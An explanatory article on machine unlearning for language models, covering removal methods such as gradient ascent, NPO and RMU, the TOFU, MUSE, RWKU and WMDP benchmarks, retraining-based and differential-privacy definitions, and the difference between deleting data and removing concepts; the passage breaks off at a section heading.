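# Why machine unlearning is hard to define, hard to do cleanly and hard to trace to training data

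## What is machine unlearning, and how is it attempted?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model to remove some data, knowledge or ability while keeping the rest. The obvious method is to delete the unwanted material from the training data and train again from scratch. Retraining large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, costs far too much to repeat for every removal request, so researchers look for cheaper ways to change the finished model.

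### From one person's records to dangerous knowledge

Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, gave the field its name in their 2015 paper *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. The year before, as Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* recounts, the European Union's top court had affirmed people's right to control what appears when someone searches for their names, and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links. Removing a link from an index is easy, but Cao and Yang also wanted systems to forget what they called the data's lineage, meaning everything computed from a record, including any model trained on it. Their motives went beyond privacy. If an attacker slips fake examples into a malware detector's training data, the detector has to forget them. They also described a lab member who lent his laptop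 to a friend. The friend searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the owner kept getting news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

Their solution used the fact that many learning algorithms of the time depended on the training data only through a small number of sums, such as counts of how often a feature occurs in malicious files. An operator who stores those sums can remove a record's influence by subtracting its share from each one and recomputing the model. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. Nothing similar works for a large neural network trained in the ordinary way, because each training step starts from the result of all the earlier steps, which leaves no separate term to subtract. Some researchers split the training data into shards in advance to recover part of the benefit.

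The EU wrote a right to erasure into Article 17 of its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and for some years privacy law drove most of the research. By 2024, people wanted unlearning for more reasons. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, sorts these into access revocation, where an owner wants private or copyrighted data withdrawn, and model correction, where a developer wants to remove something harmful, biased or out of date. A developer correcting a model often has no list of records to delete because, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a fact or a capability (something a model can reliably do across many inputs) may come from training records that nobody has identified.

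In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter novels from Llama2-7b, a language model. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with the more than 184,000 Meta had used to train the model. Asked to complete a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, the altered model named a talking cat and a dragon. Its scores on common benchmarks fell by about two points at most. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) then broadened the target from a set of books to whole fields of knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

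### What the methods have to work with

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training uses a loss, a number that is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually followed. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and repeats this step many times with new text.

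An unlearning method usually starts from two sets of text. The forget set contains examples that represent what should be removed. The retain set contains the data whose effect on the model should stay. In principle this is all the remaining training data, but in practice it is a sample or a substitute such as Wikipedia articles. Most methods then minimise a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss, sometimes with a penalty for moving far from the original model. They differ mainly in the forget loss.

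**Gradient ascent** reverses training on the forget set. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. With a retain term of weight $\lambda$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

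The first term lowers the probability of the forget text, and the second keeps the probability of the retain text high. Eldan and Russinovich rejected the plain reversed loss because most tokens in a novel aren't specific to it. If Harry introduces himself with the words "my name is" and the method penalises the correct next word, the model may unlearn how to use the phrase before it unlearns the character. Instead, they trained the model on substitute predictions, obtained partly by replacing some 1,500 names and expressions from the books with generic ones ("Quidditch" became "Skyball") and recording what the original model then predicted.

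The forget term can also keep falling forever, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed on a simple classifier that an example the model already gets wrong continues to change the weights at full strength. They call the result catastrophic collapse. When they had a language model forget two invented authors, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then got sharply worse, and on such tasks the output ended in gibberish. Adding a retain term did not prevent the decline. One can stop early, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

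**Negative preference optimisation**, or NPO, is their repair. It derives from direct preference optimisation, a way of training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected half: every forget example counts as a rejected answer. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model, the forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

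This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by a weight of $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which equals 1 at the start and shrinks as the example becomes less likely. $\beta$ controls how soon it shrinks. At $\beta=0.1$, a common choice, an answer that has become ten times less likely still has a weight of 0.89, so its updates are barely reduced. But the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a forty-token answer is about $10^{19}$ times less likely once each token has dropped to a third of its old probability, and by then the weight is 0.02. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.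 NPO is more stable, but *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning**, or RMU, leaves the output probabilities alone and goes for the activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. Li and colleagues introduced it together with WMDP. They pick one layer, draw a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ once, and keep a frozen copy of the original model. If $M(t)$ is the activation at token $t$ in that layer, the loss is

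$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t)-M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\|^2,$$

where $c$ sets the size of the target and $\alpha$ the weight of the retain term. On hazardous text the activations move towards one large, meaningless vector that later layers struggle to process. On harmless text they stay where they were. Only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it change, whereas gradient ascent and NPO, unless someone restricts them, can alter every weight in the network. Li and colleagues concede that a change confined to three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

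### Four benchmarks, and what they compare against

Two of the four main benchmarks compare an unlearned model with a retrained reference, which is the same model trained without the forget set. The other two don't use a retrained reference because of where their unlearning targets come from.

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers first fine-tune a language model (train it briefly on new data) on all 200, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictional, the model cannot have met them anywhere else, so making the retrained reference only requires fine-tuning the same starting model on the other authors, which takes little compute. For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark divides the average probability the model gives to several false answers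 by the probability it gives to a paraphrased true one. A statistical test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference. Its p-value is the "forget quality", and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. But a high p-value shows only that the test found no difference, and with two forgotten authors it has just 40 questions, which makes a difference harder to detect. That may be part of why some older methods pass with two authors and fail with 20. With 20, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed and kept most of the model's usefulness. To check for damage to other knowledge, the benchmark also asks about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world in general, topics increasingly distant from what the model was meant to forget. TOFU is small and artificial, but *Grokked Models are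 Better Unlearners* (2025) still calls it the de facto testbed for language models.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It scores a model on six criteria. Three concern what remains of the forgotten text: whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data (the privacy score). The other three concern the developer's needs: whether the model stays useful, copes with large forget sets and withstands repeated unlearning requests. The retrained reference matters most for the privacy score. An attacker tries to separate forget-set texts from similar texts that the model never saw, based on how well the model predicts them. The score is the relative difference between the attacker's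 success on the unlearned model and on the reference, and it should be close to zero. A method can miss in either direction, because an attacker can identify a forgotten text when the model predicts it abnormally badly as well as when it predicts it too well. Seven of the eight methods tested leaked severely. NPO was among the best at preventing word-for-word continuation and question answering, but it often leaked and made the model much less useful in general.

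The targets in *RWKU* (2024) are 200 famous people whom models such as Llama 3 learned about in their original training. No outside researcher can retrain Llama 3 without every page that mentions a given celebrity, so the scoring relies on questions alone. RWKU has 13,131 probes of the target, more than half of them adversarial (written to coax the knowledge out), and 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) lists RWKU's other scores, which cover reasoning, truthfulness, factuality, fluency and a set of attacks that look for traces of the training text.

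WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, 3,668 of them in the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. Experts wrote questions on precursors and components of dangerous knowledge so that the test would not reveal anything dangerous. It has no retrained reference either. Success means accuracy near 25%, the rate of blind guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and on a test of conversation. RMU took the model Zephyr-7B from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU. Although the overall MMLU loss was small, the loss was large in virology, the MMLU subject closest to the target. Guessing is also an odd goal if the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the forget set, because such a model could still work out some answers from general biology. Researchers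 still use WMDP despite these problems. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported a method that beats RMU on it, again with Wikipedia text as the retain set.

### The difficulties as Barez and colleagues framed them

WMDP assumes that a developer can use a set of documents to remove a dangerous ability from a model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt this for three reasons.

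One difficulty is defining what to remove. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is typically local, such as a particular fact or pattern, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge work together, possibly from different domains. Harmless pieces can therefore combine into a harmful skill that no forget set of hazardous texts would contain. Removing the target cleanly is also hard, because capabilities are spread through the weights and one change can affect several at once. For example, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security holes may no longer recognise them in code it is supposed to protect. A third difficulty is attribution, which means tracing what a model does back to its training data. Barez and colleagues describe a scale from identifiable data points, through knowledge scattered over many documents, to capabilities that come from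 no discrete set of examples.

They conclude that unlearning is far better suited to removing specific data than to controlling capabilities. That may be right, but the paper consists of review and argument and reports no experiments, so later evidence has to test it. Some of its claims are predictions, such as that a model stripped of weapons knowledge may develop new synthesis routes that are harder to detect. They also call removing the effect of specific training points "relatively straightforward", but it looks harder than that. In MUSE, where the forget set was a known list of texts, seven of the eight methods left clear signs that the model had trained on those texts.

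## What would it mean to have unlearned a set of examples?

Success is easiest to define when a developer has an exact list of the training examples to remove. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call this task "untraining" to distinguish it from removing a whole concept that the listed examples only illustrate. The usual standard is that the resulting model should match one retrained without those examples.

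### Matching a retrained model

Retraining without the forget set doesn't give a single model to match, though. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Both runs draw from the same probability distribution over models, so the standard compares distributions rather than individual models.

The training data is $D$, the forget set is $S$, and training on $D$ produces a random model $\mathcal{A}(D)$. An unlearning procedure $\mathcal{U}$ starts from that model and is exact when its output $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)$ has the same distribution as $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$. Retraining from scratch meets this definition trivially, but Yoon, Jun and No (2026) note in *Position* that large models can rarely meet it with less computation.

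Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, therefore use a looser version, which they adapted from earlier work by Ginart and colleagues. A procedure achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)\in R]+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. $R$ can be any region of outcomes, for instance all the models that complete a certain sentence with a certain phone number. Suppose retraining lands in that region with probability 0.10. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the unlearned model may land there with probability at most $0.10\times e^{0.1}\approx 0.111$ and at least $0.10\times e^{-0.1}\approx 0.090$. With $\varepsilon=1$ the range widens to between 0.037 and 0.272. The $\delta$ term is a small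 extra allowance. If retraining never produces a model that recites the number, a $\delta$ of 0.01 still lets unlearning produce one in a hundred runs.

Neel and colleagues also proved that some procedures meet this definition. After a deletion, their simplest one starts from the current model and takes a few gradient steps on the remaining data. This brings the weights within a known distance of the best possible weights, and the procedure then adds enough random noise to hide the remaining gap. The proof needs a convex loss, roughly one with a single valley, so that every starting point leads to the same bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the proof does not cover language models.

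The guarantee may cover only the published model. Some of the procedures also keep a copy of the weights without added noise, to speed up the next deletion, and this copy does not meet the standard. Anyone who asks for deletion has to trust the developer to keep it secret. Neel and colleagues call unlearning "perfect" only if the saved state meets the standard too.

### Why deleting an example may change nothing

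Suppose fifty documents in the training data give the opening date of a bridge, and the owner of one of them asks for its removal. A model retrained without that document would still give the right date because it would learn it from the other forty-nine, so the unlearned model should give the right date too. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that untraining removes only the additional knowledge that the model has because it trained on the forget set.

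Failure on the forget set is therefore poor evidence that a model has unlearned it. Many evaluations compare a model's answer with the original answer and count less overlap as better forgetting. Yoon and colleagues object that a model retrained without those examples may still give partly correct answers, whereas a model that refuses every question can bring the overlap close to zero while behaving nothing like the retrained model.

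How much does a model depend on a particular example? Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) supplies a measure for classifiers, which assign labels to inputs. The memorisation score of example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim\mathcal{A}(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair". If 95% of models trained with the photograph call it a chair, and only 1% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.94. Researchers have extended the idea to language models, where the corresponding score for one of the fifty documents about the bridge would be close to zero.

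An example can also affect what a model does with other inputs. The cross-influence of example $i$ on example $j$ is the same difference of probabilities for the label of $j$, that is, how much more often models get $j$ right when $i$ is in the training data. A high memorisation score does not imply high cross-influence. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, points out that models memorise both mislabelled examples and useful rare ones, and that the useful ones can be told apart only because they help the model with at least one other input.

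From the two quantities Triantafillou and colleagues predict what untraining should do:

- If both are low, as with one document out of fifty, the model should stay as it is.
- If the memorisation score is high and cross-influence is low, as with the cat labelled "chair", the model should lose that example and nothing else.
- If both are high, as might happen with one of only two photographs of a rare breed, the model should also get worse at other inputs, because retraining would have made it worse at them.

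Under this standard, unlearning should therefore worsen a model's performance on some examples outside the forget set, and a method that avoids this has left some of the forget set's influence in place.

When the forget set has many members, a developer would have to estimate the effect of deleting them all together, because scores for single examples can't simply be added. Each of the fifty documents has a score near zero, yet deleting all fifty could remove the date completely. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) similarly warns that an example's influence on itself can be a misleading measure of memorisation when the data contains near-duplicates.

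*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated these scores for three sets of images by training models on many random subsets of the data and comparing the models that had seen an example with those that had not. Few of the handwritten digits in MNIST had high scores, but a significant fraction of the examples in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two collections of everyday images, did. The high-scoring images were a mix of atypical and mislabelled ones, so deletion tends to matter most for unusual records. Feldman argues that this happens because data has a long tail of rare cases, each with so few examples that a model can only get them right by memorising them. If this is correct, preventing memorisation makes a model's predictions on rare cases worse.

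### What differential privacy gives, and for how many records

Some developers do limit memorisation on purpose. A training algorithm has differential privacy if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every set of outcomes by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus $\delta$. This is the inequality for $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning again, with the untouched model in place of the unlearned one. If someone asks for the deletion of a single record, the developer can leave the model alone and still meet the standard. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, proved that when $\delta=0$, a single record's memorisation score cannot exceed $\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$, which is about 0.05 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. (They compare training with the record against training with a random substitute in its place.)

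The guarantee weakens as deletion requests accumulate. Removing $k$ records takes $k$ steps from one dataset to the next, and each step can multiply a probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$. For 100 records at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the total is $\varepsilon=10$, and $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. An outcome with probability 0.10 after retraining could then have any probability from about 0.000005 to 1 in the untouched model. The 100 records may have had little effect, but the proof no longer rules out a large one. The same arithmetic applies to 100 copies of one record, for which the simple cap on memorisation, $\tanh(k\varepsilon/2)$, is 0.9999. Che and colleagues showed that the true cap for copies is lower, so this formula overstates how fast the protection weakens.

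Private training also reduces accuracy. The standard method limits how far each example can move the weights and adds noise at every step. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) measured the effect on image encoders, networks that turn pictures into numerical descriptions for other programs to use. Without privacy, accuracy on a later task was 69.4%. It fell to 54.2% at $\varepsilon=20$ and to 33.7% at $\varepsilon=8$, while the memorisation measure fell from 0.307 to 0.107. Part of the loss may be specific to this kind of training, in which each example affects the updates for its entire batch, which the standard method handles badly. Even so, accuracy had roughly halved by $\varepsilon=8$, where the formal guarantee is still weak because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of almost 3,000.

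### Problems with the standard

For a large model, the most obvious problem is the compute needed to retrain models for comparison. Retraining Llama2-7b once would take as much compute as Meta's original training run, and one model provides little information about a distribution. To tell a probability of 0.10 from one of 0.11, a developer would need about 900 retrained models just to reduce the standard error to 0.01, the size of the gap. That is more than 160 million GPU-hours for a single region of outcomes. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of this type generally impossible to audit, and replaces the comparison with a test of statistical independence that needs no retrained model. By its main theorem, passing this test, together with a limit on lost usefulness, implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense.

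*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) raises a deeper objection, that training with or without an example can lead to the same model. A training step depends only on the average gradient over a batch of examples, and many different batches have nearly the same average. An owner who has logged the weights before each step and the batch used for it can therefore doctor the log. For every batch that contains the example to be deleted, the owner tries random batches of other examples and substitutes the one whose update lands closest to the next recorded weights. The log then appears to show training without the example, though the final model hasn't changed. The paper compares this to building a castle with Lego borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical blocks and only one block was used, the builder can return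 the spare to whichever friend asks first and leave the castle alone.

Thudi and colleagues tested this substitution on a small image classifier trained on MNIST. With batches of 1,000 examples, the substitute updates matched the originals to within about $10^{-6}$, and the error stayed below $10^{-4}$ even when the substitutes came from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. They tested only sampled steps from one network, and they say a stricter check might detect the forgery. But they also proved that such substitutes exist for batch training in general. The same weights can therefore count as trained with an example or without it, so the weights alone can't be used to prove whether a model has unlearned it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be judged only by the procedure used.

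The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition withstands this objection better than their paper suggests, because it already applies to a procedure. Neel and colleagues explicitly distinguish it from the weaker requirement that a model *could* have come from retraining. In the example of the cat labelled "chair", an owner who leaves the model untouched can forge a log that omits the photograph. But untouched models call the cat a chair 95% of the time and retrained ones 1%, so with $\delta=0$, leaving the model untouched fails the definition for any $\varepsilon$ below about 4.6. Thudi and colleagues reply that the owner could also rig how training samples its batches until the two distributions agree, but that would change the training algorithm, which the definition fixes in advance.

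Their attack shows that an outsider who receives a model, or even a complete log, can't tell which procedure the owner ran. They accept that methods with proofs give real guarantees, but add that someone still has to verify that the owner used one. They suggest techniques that let an outsider confirm that a particular program ran on particular data.

Even full retraining on the remaining data can reveal what someone deleted. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, show this with a "model" that is just the sum of its data. Suppose the database is either $\{-2,-1,2\}$ or $\{-2,1,2\}$, so the published sum is $-1$ or $1$. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. Retraining on what remains gives $2$ in the first case and $-2$ in the second. An observer who sees only the new sum, but knows how people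 react, can work out whether the deleted middle record was $-1$ or $1$. In a more realistic case, a published model exposes one person's membership of a group, and many others in the group then withdraw. The group's absence from the next model then reveals that person's membership. The definition from Ginart and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that people choose what to delete independently of the model. Chourasia and Shah want to drop that assumption, and they show that deleted records then stay private only if training also protects the records that remain. This is a good reason not to treat a match with retraining as a complete privacy guarantee.

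A retrained model can also reveal the answers by inferring them. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) questioned models about 20 invented authors from TOFU, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply revealed the information to be forgotten. A model trained on all the authors leaked on 98.25% of direct questions, and one retrained without the 20 still leaked on 23.75%. On indirect questions, which describe an author without naming them, the figures were 15.60% and 3.60%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the retraining definition is not fully sufficient, and aim instead to minimize leakage.

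The 23.75% figure probably overstates the problem. In the paper's example of a leak, the question asks what an author drew from his home city of Baku, and the retrained model mentions its rich history and diverse culture, which anyone could guess from the question. The underlying disagreement is still real, because a retrained model that can infer a fact is no use as a reference to someone who wants the model never to state it. If the goal is untraining, inferring a fact from other data is acceptable, so a method that leaks less than the retrained model is not better for it. RMU differed from the retrained model in both directions, leaking on far fewer direct questions (4%) but far more indirect ones (14.55%).

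### Scores that depend on one answer

TOFU's forget quality compares the unlearned model with the reference only on a fixed set of answers. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when those answers change. The paper reports the score as a logarithm, so 0 is a perfect match and lower is worse. For two authors the model was meant to forget, gradient ascent improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03. When the benchmark's paraphrased answers were replaced with the original wording, the score dropped to −31.05, and the model still recited that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The score of −5.03 was already well short of a pass on TOFU, but it would have been wrong to read even the improvement as partial forgetting.

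*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a similar case with NPO. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the new reply's word overlap with it fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the model had only rephrased the answer, and the reply still contained the sensitive detail.

To avoid dependence on chosen answers, Cho and colleagues have each model generate its own and check how likely the other model finds them. With $p_r$ for the retrained model, $p_u$ for the unlearned one and $x$ for a question, their measure, FADE, is

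$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_r(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{p_r(y\mid x)}{p_u(y\mid x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_u(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{p_u(y\mid x)}{p_r(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The distance between models is zero when they agree completely. Retrained models also differ from one another, so Cho and colleagues trained three with different random seeds and used the distance between them as the target. They tested five unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 100 answers per question. None got near the target. NPO levelled off far above it, and gradient ascent moved further away the longer it ran.

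Retrained and unlearned models differ, for example, when asked about the profession of an invented author's father. The three retrained models guess. They give "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%, and all three also give some probability to dermatologist, photographer or accountant. After NPO, the probability of the videographer answer is about one in 80 billion, and the model produces rambling text about other jobs. After gradient ascent, it repeats the word "narratives". A model trained to prefer refusals sometimes declines to answer and sometimes answers that the father is a civil engineer, the fact it was supposed to forget.

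The logarithms in FADE have no upper limit, so gibberish can dominate the score, and a fluent model that retains the whole forget set may score closer to the reference than a broken model that retains none of it. FADE gives good evidence that these methods fail to imitate retraining, but weaker evidence about how much of the forget set is left. It also requires a retrained model.

A definition can be right even when checking it directly takes a lot of compute. Differential privacy is established by a proof about the algorithm, not by retraining on every possible pair of datasets, and Neel and colleagues obtained their guarantee for convex models in the same way. Language models have no such proof, so for now it is more realistic to retrain at small scale and find out which less compute-intensive measurements can be trusted. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) did something close to this. It ran twelve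 metrics on versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that were known to have or to lack the target knowledge, and checked whether each metric could distinguish them and whether its results held up after harmless changes to the model. Such tests can expose a bad metric, but one that passes may still fail on a much larger model, where training a reference model to detect the error is impractical.

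## Where does a concept or a capability begin and end?

The owner of a document can say exactly what should be removed, but a developer who wants a language model to lose its knowledge of poisons usually has only a sample of the training texts that knowledge came from. The developer hopes that the method will also remove what the model learned from the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this task has a different correct outcome from untraining, even when the forget set is the same. They call only this task "unlearning", but most researchers use that word for both, so "concept removal" is clearer.

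### Removing examples that nobody listed

Let $S^{\text{full}}$ be every example in the training data $D$ that shows some concept or behaviour. The developer's forget set $S$ is usually only part of it. Triantafillou and colleagues define concept removal as a procedure $\mathcal{U}$ for which

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D),S,D)\;\approx\;\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S^{\text{full}}),$$

where $\approx$ means that nobody could tell the two distributions over models apart. For untraining, the right-hand side is $\mathcal{A}(D\setminus S)$. The procedure receives the same $S$ in both cases, but concept removal has to generalise to examples that it never received, much as training generalises to new inputs.

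Their illustration is a dataset of shapes with many circles and few stars. The forget set contains two of the circles and one star, and the original model gets every shape right. After untraining, the model still gets the two circles right, because it could have learned about circles from the other ones, but it gets the star wrong. After concept removal, it gets all circles and stars wrong and all other shapes right. The illustration assumes that a model trained without circles and stars would get them all wrong, but a real model might get some right by generalising from other shapes.

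The outcomes of untraining and concept removal differ most when the model has not memorised anything in the forget set. Untraining should then leave the model as it is, while concept removal may require a large change. The two tasks also need different evidence. If an attacker can't tell that the forget-set texts were in the training data, that is a good sign for untraining but means little for concept removal, because the model may have learned the same things from other texts on the subject.

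### Why examples don't fix a boundary

A partial forget set does not determine the rest of the concept. Ten papers about one dangerous bacterium could represent that bacterium, dangerous bacteria in general or microbiology, and each interpretation gives a different $S^{\text{full}}$ and a different reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues accept this, and add that nobody may be able to list the whole set. Outside researchers usually can't inspect a large pretrained model's training data, so their forget set may even contain texts that the model wasn't trained on.

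They also acknowledge that the definition applies only if leaving out some well-defined part of the training data would give a meaningful reference. Their counterexample is edge detection, the ability to find the outlines of things in an image. A model can learn this from many different kinds of example, so there is no natural subset to leave out. Many of the abilities that worry developers look more like edge detection than like circles. For instance, writing code that exploits a security hole draws on ordinary programming, and a model trained without any programming would be a poor guide to how a safe coding assistant should behave.

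*From Domains to Instances* (2026) tries to describe the boundary more precisely by separating whole domains, such as "Harry Potter", from single statements, such as "Ron is 16 years old". It also distinguishes a developer's actual forget set from an ideal one that covers the underlying information in every wording. But it defines a domain only as a coherent area of meaning, which leaves open whether a review of a Harry Potter film belongs to the Harry Potter domain. For a practical reference, it falls back on retraining without the actual forget set, which is the reference for untraining.

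*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the scope of a forget example as an equivalence class, which contains all texts that represent the same unit of knowledge for the task at hand. This definition works well for paraphrases and translations but less well for whole subjects, because equivalence is transitive. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A weapon recipe resembles a paper on a related pesticide, which resembles a textbook chapter on the same reactions, and after enough steps the class contains most of chemistry. The forget set does not determine where the class should end, so someone has to decide.

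Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, replace the list with two probability distributions, one for the material to remove and one for the material to keep. They look for the smallest set of training examples whose deletion leaves a dataset far from the unwanted distribution and close to the wanted one. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution substitutes for another. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) bases the definition on hypothesis testing instead, and also addresses which examples to flag and how many.

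This approach shows how overlap limits what deletion can achieve. Suppose the two distributions are bell curves of the same width, with centres $d$ widths apart, so that their divergence is $d^2/2$. The developer allows the edited data to shift by 0.1 widths from the wanted curve. If $d=3$, the edited data can reach a divergence of $3.1^2/2\approx 4.8$ from the unwanted curve. If $d=0.5$, as might happen with medical and military uses of the same biology, it can reach only $0.6^2/2=0.18$. Deleting different examples cannot raise this limit unless the developer accepts a larger shift away from the wanted material. Someone also still has to sort the examples that define the two curves.

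Bogen, Cooper and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), which Triantafillou co-wrote. They see no obvious way to turn an aim like removing "Spiderman" or "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" into a task for an algorithm. A developer can drop a particular copyrighted picture of Spiderman before training, but "Spiderman" is a pattern that a model learns from many pictures. Even a model trained without any of the copyrighted pictures might draw something that resembles him.

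### Is it a matter of data or of policy?

Yoon and colleagues would therefore reserve "unlearning" for dataset deletion and stop using it for concept removal. Triantafillou and colleagues call dataset deletion "untraining", so the two groups use "unlearning" in opposite senses. Yoon and colleagues would call the other methods names such as alignment, suppression, editing or obfuscation. Under their classification, gradient ascent and NPO suppress outputs, RMU obfuscates internal representations, and Eldan and Russinovich edited what their model associates with Harry Potter.

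Yoon and colleagues hold that the training data can't settle exactly what a model should forget, because that depends on what the developer wants the product to do. If a developer wants a model to forget how to help with bombs, someone has to decide whether it should lose only step-by-step weapon instructions or also the chemistry behind them. "Forget Stephen King" could mean the facts of his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations. Even a single fact has unclear boundaries. A model meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France could still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

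This is right about who decides, but it doesn't rule out a reference model in every case. Once a publisher and a developer have agreed that "Stephen King" means the text of his novels, they can search the training data for that text, and the definition of Triantafillou and colleagues applies. The chemistry case is harder because the policy concerns what people do with the knowledge. One paragraph about a solvent can help a student and a bomb-maker equally, so a search can't sort such paragraphs into those to remove and those to keep.

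Deleting a dataset can also require removing a capability. Yoon and colleagues imagine a company that trains a model on step-by-step mathematical solutions generated by another company's model, without permission. The other company demands their removal. By then the first company's model may have gained a general skill at mathematical reasoning. This would be a derived capability, meaning a competence that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. Since the standard is a model retrained without the solutions, the unlearned model has to lose whatever skill the retrained one would lack.

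Suppose the model solved 40% of a set of new problems before it was trained on the solutions in the disputed dataset and 60% afterwards, and that retraining without those solutions would bring it back to 40%. The developer then trains it to refuse every problem in the dataset. A test on those problems would show complete forgetting, although the model still solves 60% of the new ones and the developer has kept the whole benefit. Yoon and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to include new tasks that draw on the suspected skill, and to compare the score with the retrained model's. An ordinary check for usefulness would count the same 60% as a success. Yoon and colleagues accept that, by their standard, a method designed to preserve the skill may be useful but isn't unlearning.

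### Is it enough not to answer?

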